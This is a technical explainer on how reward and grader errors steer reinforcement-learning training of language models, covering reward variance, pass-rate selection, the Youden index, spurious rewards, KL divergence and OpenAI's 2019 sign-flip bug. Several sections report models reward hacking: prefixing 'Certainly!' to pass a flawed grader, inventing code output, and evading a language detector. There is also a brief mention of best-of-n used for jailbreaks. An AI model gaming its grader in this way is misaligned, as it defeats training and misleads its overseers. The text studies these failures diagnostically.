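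The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The negative correlation for accuracy is therefore partly a result of that choice, and they warn that it won't hold for every set of reward models.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every language model, and training with it produced the largest rise in the score it assigned. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise by a corresponding amount. The best reward model differed between language models.

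### Speed and direction

Negating a reward leaves its variance unchanged but reverses its ranking of every pair, so an accuracy of *a* becomes 1 − *a*, ignoring ties. Variance helps predict how fast training will change the model, while accuracy is evidence of whether the change will be an improvement.

A team that chose a reward model by variance alone could pick the negation of the first one in the table, and that negation ranks 66% of Pythia's pairs backwards. Averaging variance with accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent this, although in the first experiment that average predicted the rise in the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94. When accuracy is itself averaged over Pythia's answers and other models' answers, the first reward model scores about 0.64 and its negation about 0.49. The reward model trained on none of Pythia's answers also scores about 0.49, although it ranks most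 pairs correctly. The negation's high variance makes up for its low accuracy in the average. Checking separately whether accuracy is above one half avoids the problem.

Accuracy is much less useful for predicting the size of the improvement. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They tried versions of accuracy that don't count ranking errors that, according to their theory, are unlikely to do harm. These versions usually predicted the rise in the true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

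Initial variance can also be misleading about training speed. Shang and colleagues describe a task where the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. If the mediocre answer is much likelier than the best one at first, training makes the model give it almost every time, and progress then stalls. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 prevents this. If the best answer starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 10%, the initial variance is 0.32 under the original reward and 0.04 under the changed one, so the reward that trains more slowly starts with about eight times the variance. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

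### Pass or fail

For maths and programming, the reward is often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the model's answer to a given problem passes. The mean reward is p. The mean of the squared reward is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is the second minus the square of the first:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p).

If a model passes a problem with probability p and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward's variance is p(1 − p). The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and is 0 when the model always passes or always fails. Swapping pass and fail turns p into 1 − p, which leaves the variance unchanged. A problem the model solves 10% of the time therefore has the same variance, 0.09, as one it solves 90% of the time.

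At the first step of training, negating the reward also reverses the gradient's direction without changing its size, because it negates the average reward for every setting of the weights. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't affect this step, since the model hasn't moved yet.

After that, the two paths diverge. Consider a toy model with a single logit that determines whether it passes, trained in very small steps. The gradient is p(1 − p), and the pass rate changes at a speed of p²(1 − p)². Starting from p = 0.1, it moves at 0.0081 per unit of time in either direction. Moving up towards 0.5 increases the variance and speeds up learning, while moving down towards 0 does the opposite. After 26.6 units of time, the results are:

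| Starting pass rate | With the correct reward | With the negated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 3% |
| 90% | 97% | 10% |

The negated reward thus lowers the pass rate by 7 percentage points on the first problem and by 80 on the second, although the two problems have equal reward variance. On both problems, the final pass rates under the correct and negated rewards differ by 87 points. Most of this difference comes from the gain under the correct reward on the first problem, and from the loss under the negated reward on the second. In general, the correct reward can raise a pass rate of p by at most 1 − p, and the negated reward can lower it by at most p. The variance is the product of these two limits, so it stays the same if they are swapped and can't be used to tell which is larger.

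Details of the training method can add to the difference. The penalty pulls the model back towards where it started, whatever the sign of the reward. *DAPO* stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28% within a round of updates, but stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. Negating the reward swaps which limit applies to each token.

### Choosing problems by pass rate

Since problems with a pass rate near 0 or 1 teach the model little, many training methods look for problems in between. The idea comes from curriculum design, the study of which tasks to give a learner and when. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based their method on the zone of proximal development, a concept from educational psychology for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Their score for a task is

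p(p* − p),

where p* is the highest success rate any policy can achieve. For a simple learner, they prove that picking the task with the highest score maximizes the expected progress of the next step, provided p* is the same for every task.

This score equals p(1 − p) when p* = 1, but otherwise it can change when the reward is negated. Suppose that, because of luck, even the best policy succeeds only 50% of the time, and the learner succeeds 40% of the time. The score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the goal is to fail instead, the learner already fails 60% of the time and could learn to always fail, so the score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In both cases, p(1 − p) is 0.24.

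The shorter formula, p(1 − p), became more widely used. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that popular ways of choosing practice levels for simulated robots often favoured levels the robots had already mastered. They proposed scoring levels by p(1 − p), which they call learnability, and interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement. By default, their method tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and draws half of the training levels from those. It beat the existing methods in all four test domains.

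*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies the score to language models. At each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each question in a pool about four times as large as needed, then trains on the questions with the highest p(1 − p). The table compares training with and without this selection. "Fewer steps" means how much sooner training with selection matched the best accuracy of training without it.

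| Training algorithm | Maths dataset | Fewer steps | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 times | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 1.9 times | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed sources) | 1.5 times | 35.5% → 37.1% |

The extra attempts lengthened each PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps takes roughly half the time. VinePPO, a variant of PPO that already samples many more answers, needed only 2.5% more time per step.

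Foster and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that the improvement from one small step is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the model. *MMR1* (2025), on models that work with images and text, gives a lower limit on the improvement that is also proportional to the variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes p(1 − p) from Foster and colleagues' upper limit, but it still favors problems with middling pass rates. In the one-logit model, the gradient after the division is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at a pass rate of 10% or 90% and 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%.

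A simpler approach is to discard only the groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *DAPO* does this and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In its tests on a 2024 mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% with plain GRPO, 42% with four other improvements, and 50% with this filter added. The filter also discards the same groups if the reward is negated. With 16 answers per problem, the chance of a uniform group is 19% at a pass rate of either 10% or 90%, and 85% at either 1% or 99%.

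Later methods are mostly variations on the same idea. *VCRL* (2025) ranks each prompt by the variance of its group's rewards, divided by the maximum possible variance. *Question Begets Question* (2026) generates variants of competition problems and picks 300 for each round of training, favouring those the model solves in about half of its attempts. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses a weaker model to remove easy problems, then keeps those that the model being trained solves sometimes but not too often.

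*DAPO*'s filter does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the filter held back further improvement while adding computation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty and neglects the hard ones, where the model most needs to improve. It instead samples more answers to hard problems, so that a rare success is more likely to appear.

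Some methods treat pass rates near 0 and near 1 differently because each presents a different practical problem. When the pass rate is near 0, the model has hardly any successes to learn from, so *POPE* (2026) gives it extra information to guide its exploration. When the pass rate is near 1, failures are rare, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) makes them more common by having the model continue from the opening part of a failed answer.

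### Trusted and reversed graders

The symmetry of p(1 − p) is harmless when the team trusts its grader. *DAPO*, for example, rewrote 17,000 maths problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a simple program can check reliably. There is then little doubt about the direction of the reward, and the score is only needed to find the problems where computing time is most useful. Problems with pass rates of 10% and 90%, which score the same, can both be worth some training.

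But the same selection methods work the same way with a grader that swaps right and wrong. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time then has a recorded pass rate of 10%. Its reward variance is still 0.09, and *DAPO*'s filter is just as likely to keep it. *Question Begets Question* would rank the problems in the same order, because 3 passes out of 8 are as close to half as 5 are. The recorded pass rate would also rise during training, as it does with a correct grader, because GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

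A team that knows roughly how hard the problems are can spot the mistake from the initial pass rate, p. If a capable model fails 90% of simple additions, for example, the team has reason to inspect the grader. Recording only p(1 − p) loses this information, so it makes sense to log both. The check becomes harder as these methods spread to tasks without an answer key. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), for instance, uses the variation in answers' scores under a written list of criteria, and people may not know in advance what average score to expect.

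A selection method that treats hard and easy problems differently still needs this check. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) strengthens the effect of rare correct answers to hard problems. If the grader were reversed, problems the model usually solves would look hard and its occasional mistakes would look like rare successes, so the method would reinforce those mistakes even more strongly.

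## Unreliable graders: how fast a model learns and in which direction

Most graders fall between perfect and completely reversed, passing some wrong answers and failing some correct ones. The Youden index combines the rates of these two errors into one number, and in a simple model of training, its sign determines whether a language model gets better or worse.

### From error rates to a learning signal

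Suppose a grader gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a correct answer that fails. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct answers that pass, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. The Youden index is

J = TPR − FPR.

It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and −1 for a grader that gets every verdict backwards.

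J also measures how much of the learning signal gets through. Let r* be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the expected reward is

FPR + J × r*,

which equals TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one. Training methods such as GRPO subtract the average reward for the prompt. If the model answers correctly with probability a, that average is FPR + J × a, so the FPR cancels and the expected difference is

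J × (r* − a).

A perfect grader would give r* − a, so J scales the signal. A J of 0.3 leaves 30% of it, and a negative J reverses it.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ. Suppose a grader passes 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so J = 0.3, and the model is right 40% of the time. Then 62% of its answers pass and σ is 0.49. On average, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.37 and a wrong one gets −0.25. With a perfect grader, the figures would be 1.22 and −0.82.

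### The learning equation

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how a model's accuracy on a prompt changes during GRPO training. In its simplest form, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

da/dt = η × (J/σ) × a²(1 − a)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever a is strictly between 0 and 1, so there are three regimes:

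- If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 1.
- If J is 0, accuracy doesn't change on average, although single runs can drift either way because each update uses only a few answers.
- If J is negative, accuracy falls towards 0.

Rad and colleagues describe the first regime as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow the model down but don't change where it ends up. Their rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 doubles the training needed. The rule works well when the model's accuracy is in the middle of the range, but badly when it is near 100%. With the 80%/50% grader, going from 20% to 80% accuracy takes 3.4 times as long as with a perfect grader, close to the 3.3 that the rule gives. Going from 80% to 99% takes about eight times as long as with a perfect grader. The perfect grader's σ shrinks as the model's mistakes become rare, which magnifies the remaining signal, while the unreliable grader's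 σ stays above 0.4 because it still marks some correct answers wrong.

If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the grader's errors also affect the final accuracy. The model settles where the penalty balances the reward, which is above the starting accuracy if J is positive and below it if J is negative. The closer J is to zero, the closer the final accuracy is to the starting accuracy.

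### Reversing every verdict

Swapping "pass" and "fail" in the 80%/50% grader gives a second grader that passes 20% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table compares the two graders for a model that is right 40% of the time.

| | Original grader | Reversed grader |
|---|---|---|
| Size of J | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Variance of the verdicts | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Mutual information between verdict and correctness | 0.069 bits | 0.069 bits |
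| J with its sign | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Predicted change in accuracy | rises | falls |

The measures in the first three rows are the same for a grader and its reverse, because they capture how strongly the verdicts are related to correctness, regardless of direction. A team that knew its grader had a J of −0.3 could swap the verdicts and have a usable grader with a J of 0.3.

Swapping the verdicts leaves σ unchanged at every accuracy, so the equation predicts that accuracy changes at the same speed in the opposite direction. The reversed grader would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 20% in the same time the original takes to raise it from 20% to 80%. This assumes there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

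### Training with deliberate errors

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 training problems with automatic tests and changed the test verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 13%.

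| J | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. Training stopped while the scores were still far apart, so it is unknown whether noisy graders would eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

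The equation can explain why the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. When the model is right 13% of the time, a grader that makes only false negatives passes few answers, so σ is small and J/σ is about 2.3 times as large as for a grader that makes only false positives. Above 50% accuracy, J/σ is larger for the grader that makes only false positives. False positives should therefore slow learning more on hard problems, and false negatives more on easy ones.

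The last row is harder to explain. A grader with a J of −0.1 should at first move the model at only about 7% of the speed that a perfect grader would, but it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. They tested no J below −0.1, so they never compared a grader with its exact reversal.

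Lv, Xie and colleagues had already reversed rewards in mathematics in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share f of the problems. This gives a TPR of 1 − f and an FPR of f, so J = 1 − 2f.

With no swaps, the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions swapped, where J is 0.2, it reached 72.02%. With 50% swapped, where J is 0, the model failed to learn.

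The grader was right about every answer on 60% of the questions and reversed every grade on the other 40%, so these swaps aren't independent errors. If the model had learned each question separately, it would have got worse on the reversed ones. Its high score on new problems suggests that it mostly learned general habits, and that the correctly graded questions had more influence than the reversed ones. Lv and colleagues also argue that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does less harm than one might expect.

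They support this with a reward that ignored correctness and gave 0.025 for each of 40 phrases, such as "first, I need to", that appeared in an answer. The score peaked at 70.21% and then fell because the model started rethinking its solutions for so long that it ran out of space before answering.

J doesn't fully predict how much noise a model can tolerate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of questions had swapped rewards. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning but no decline. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it learned less even with correct rewards. Chance may also have contributed. Grading errors weaken the signal but not the random variation from sampling a few answers at a time, so a model that rarely succeeds may drift away from correct answers before the signal accumulates.

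### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J is an average over all of a model's answers, and training changes which answers the model gives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or answer, such as its wording. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error.

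Gupta and Joshi trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The grader passed every correct answer, but it also passed any answer containing a particular word. They report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

In the first case, the model began its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly. Every answer then passed, so the reward no longer favored further improvement. In the second, the model wrote Python code that it could not run and then made up the output.

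The learning equation can't produce this collapse. The grader passed every correct answer, so its TPR was 1, and since FPR can't exceed 1, J was never negative. The equation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but this grader passes wrong answers that contain code and fails the others. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 90 work through the sum, 18 of them correctly, and 10 contain code and a made-up result. The grader passes 10 of the 82 wrong answers, so J is 0.88. But writing code always gets a reward of 1, while working through the sum gets 0.2 on average, so training moves the model towards code until it never gets a sum right.

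This is a direction error in part of the reward, since the grader rewards something it should discourage. To detect it, Egashira and colleagues propose the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would have given to all the answers containing the trigger. It is negative when answers with the trigger are worse than usual. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because the model didn't use them often enough for the false rewards to reinforce them.

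Conditional advantage changes sign if someone swaps right and wrong. But to calculate it, someone must first think of the trigger and have correct verdicts for at least a sample of answers.

Two other experiments show that initial error rates can be misleading. In the first, the grader accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct number, and accuracy stopped improving early. In the second, the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. The initial false positive rate fell, so J rose, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

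In the other experiment, the grader failed every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost every correct answer, so J started close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic after a delay. They learned even though this grader's J started near 0, while the "python" grader, whose J started high, led to collapse.

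Using an accurate grader at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Collapse also happens with graders that nobody deliberately broke. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the grader, another language model, tended to pass answers that opened with generic reasoning phrases. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But models don't learn to exploit every loophole. In another study they cover, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8 points, yet the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

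### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported results that seem to contradict the whole analysis. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. The table gives the reported gain on MATH-500 and the implied value of J for each reward.

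| An answer earns the reward if | J | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| it is correct | 1 | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer | probably positive | 27.1 |
| it matches a chosen incorrect answer | negative | 24.1 |
| a random draw says so | 0 | 21.4 |
| it has the right format | unclear | 13.8 |

The equation predicts that random rewards cause no average change and that incorrect rewards cause a decline. The incorrect reward gives credit for only one particular wrong answer to each question, so it isn't an exact reversal of the correct reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tests the exact reversal, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one.

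According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including the original paper, with standard evaluations. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

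A better prompt can't explain why a random reward would bring out the same ability, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the limits that GRPO places on each update. Suppose training can raise or lower a token's probability by at most 20% per round. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, so only the lower limit affects it. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off some of the downward pushes, so tokens that are already likely become more likely. If the model's most common habits are good ones, its accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-Math, the suspected habit is reasoning in the style of computer code. That habit helped here, although code ruined the models trained with the "python" grader.

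Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons could also raise or lower Qwen's score on contaminated problems.

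Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable but doesn't improve accuracy by itself. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce. They also found gains outside the Qwen family and in settings without contamination.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found problems with all three. They took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. Random rewards raised one version's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

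Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. In another test, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They conclude that the training brings out abilities that the model already has but doesn't reliably use, provided that the prompt indicates the task.

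The results also vary a great deal. Four of eight runs produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points, and the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions from the same late stage of OLMo's training. Variation in both directions is roughly as expected at J = 0, where single runs drift by chance, but the equation doesn't explain such a large average gain.

The explanations are compatible. Memorization could explain the gap between MATH-500 and newer tests, but not the gains on freshly generated problems. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. They see agreement, however, that a model's existing behavior can override the effect the J analysis predicts.

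### Inferring direction from a benchmark gain

A large benchmark gain is strong evidence that a reward has the right sign only if a reversed reward would be much less likely to produce the same gain. Suppose a team is 99% sure of the sign before training, and a correct reward produces a 20-point gain in 95% of runs. If a reversed reward would do so in only 5% of runs, seeing the gain raises the odds that the sign is right from 99:1 to about 1,900:1. If a reversed reward would do so in 80% of runs, the odds rise only to about 118:1. Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 may be closer to the second case, since rewarding incorrect answers raised its score by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

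A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because it can happen when J isn't negative. Llama got worse with a J of 0.4, and the "python" grader ruined the model trained with it even though J was never negative.

One remedy is to train a second copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two. For Qwen2.5-Math, this leaves 7.7 points that depend on the reward being correct. Because single runs vary so much, the comparison needs several runs of each kind. Gupta and Joshi recommend this baseline, along with models from more than one family and tests written after the models' training data was collected.

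Checking the grader directly takes less work. If people find 50 correct and 50 wrong answers and run them through the 80%/50% grader, the estimate of J has a standard error of about 0.09, so a true value of 0.3 would typically give an estimate more than three standard errors above zero. A reversed grader's estimate would typically be equally far below zero. But the team has to repeat the check on new answers during training. In the example with the made-up code, J was 0.88 at the start, and the check would reveal the problem only later, as more of the wrong answers contained code and passed.

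## Distance moved in training, the 2019 sign error, and distances between rewards

A benchmark score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the reward, so teams also track how far training has moved a model from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. Then

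KL = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the trained model.

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. Suppose the original model picks evenly among 100 answers, and the trained model picks evenly among 50 of them. Each remaining answer is twice as likely as before, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is the same whether training kept the best 50 answers or the worst 50.

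Training programs often use the divergence as a penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of several continuations, a reward model r learned from their choices, and the training algorithm maximized

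R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept the model varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model could score properly. It was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only the tone, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without it, the model repeated words such as "easily" over and over.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has mostly kept its original abilities. But a model that can still write well can also do so in pursuit of a reversed reward.

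### Best of n and worst of n

The symmetry is exact in best-of-n sampling, which improves a model's answers without training. A program draws n answers from the original model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that each single answer is very unlikely. Let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the original model's answers that score lower. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for the original model, and the divergence is

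KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If the program returns the answer with the *lowest* score instead, 1 − u replaces u throughout and the integral has the same value.

| n | KL (nats), best or worst | Expected quantile, best | Expected quantile, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
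| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Replacing KL with another divergence doesn't help. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for several others, and they too depend only on n. For example, swapping the two models in the KL formula gives n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats for n = 16 whether we select for the highest or lowest reward. People select in both directions. Beirami and colleagues mention that best-of-n is used both to make models behave better and to jailbreak them (get answers that their safety training should prevent).

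Many papers have treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. It is too high when the same answer is likely to come up more than once among the n samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is about 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for most long answers. The error is much larger for a model that can only answer 0 or 1, each with probability one half. The divergence for such a model is at most 0.69 nats, reached when it always gives the same answer, but the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

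Ties can also break the symmetry. Suppose answers either pass or fail, and the original model passes 10% of the time. The best of 16 answers passes 81% of the time, with a divergence of 1.42 nats. The worst of 16 almost always fails, but the divergence is only 0.11 nats because the model was already failing 90% of the time. The divergence here depends on the sign of the reward, but it gives no more information about direction than the recorded pass rate does.

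### The sign error at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues report that they accidentally trained GPT-2 on a reversed reward. OpenAI's September 2019 blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, describes the accident in nearly the same words. A bug introduced by a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model was optimized for negative sentiment, but its output stayed close to natural language.

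Neither account gives the faulty formula, but flipping the penalty's sign would leave it working as a penalty if "the reward" means the whole of R, which already contains the penalty. Negating R would turn the penalty into a bonus for text that is improbable under the original model, and flipping the penalty's own sign as well would turn it back into a penalty.

| What the algorithm maximizes | Expected result |
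|---|---|
| r − β log(π/π₀) | positive, fluent text |
| −r + β log(π/π₀) | incoherent text |
| −r − β log(π/π₀) | negative, fluent text |

The middle row fits the researchers' remark that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, and the last row fits what they got.

Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the tone was positive. The reward model therefore gave explicit text very low scores. With the sign reversed, training favoured those low scores, and the language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

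A small calculation shows how a rare kind of text could take over so completely. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r/β). Suppose β = 0.5 and there are only three kinds of continuation, with the invented scores and starting probabilities below.

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Trained on r | Trained on −r |
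|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 30% | 76% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 2% |
| Explicit | −4 | 1% | almost 0% | 98% |

The low score for explicit text hardly matters when the sign is correct, since the model rarely wrote any, but it matters more than everything else when the sign is wrong, because negating the reward turns its lowest scores into its highest.

In this example the divergence is 0.46 nats with the correct sign and 4.39 with the wrong one, so at a fixed β it depends on the sign. As the penalty gets stronger, both values approach the variance of r divided by 2β², which is the same for either sign. In their sentiment experiments, however, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats. Holding the divergence at a target makes it the same for either sign. Picking the best, or the worst, of about 60,000 samples also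 gives a divergence of 10 nats.

The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Gibberish would also have been bad for the experiment, but it would have been harmless to read and easy to notice. The KL penalty was meant to prevent gibberish, and it did so as well with the wrong reward as it would have with the right one.

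They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop the line when they see a fault. Any labeller could then have stopped the training run. This suggests that labellers were rating the model's output during training and saw the problem, but could respond only with low ratings. If those ratings were used to train the reward model, they would have helped it recognize explicit text, and with the sign reversed, it would then have steered the language model more effectively toward producing such text.

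An automatic alarm could also have caught the error, but only if it tracked the reward model's own scores. Ziegler and colleagues scaled r to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text. The variance would still be 1 after a sign flip. As training went on, the reward model's average score would fall below 0, while the flipped reward would rise, as it does with a reversed grader.

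### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A labeller can tell that explicit text is wrong because they know what the task is. Some measures work similarly, by comparing a reward with a trusted reference reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best known of these, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

EPIC puts both rewards in a standard form before comparing them. A plain numerical difference would be misleading, because it is small between two tiny opposite rewards and large between a reward and 1,000 times itself.

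The first step removes potential shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policies. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, independently of each other. In words, the formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. Shaping lowers the average reward for leaving any state by that state's potential, apart from a constant. The two averages therefore change by exactly enough to cancel the γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) that shaping added, and the last term cancels what remains.

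Next, EPIC draws transitions from a chosen distribution and calculates the correlation between the two standardized rewards. A correlation doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive number, so this step takes care of scale. Finally,

EPIC distance = √((1 − correlation)/2).

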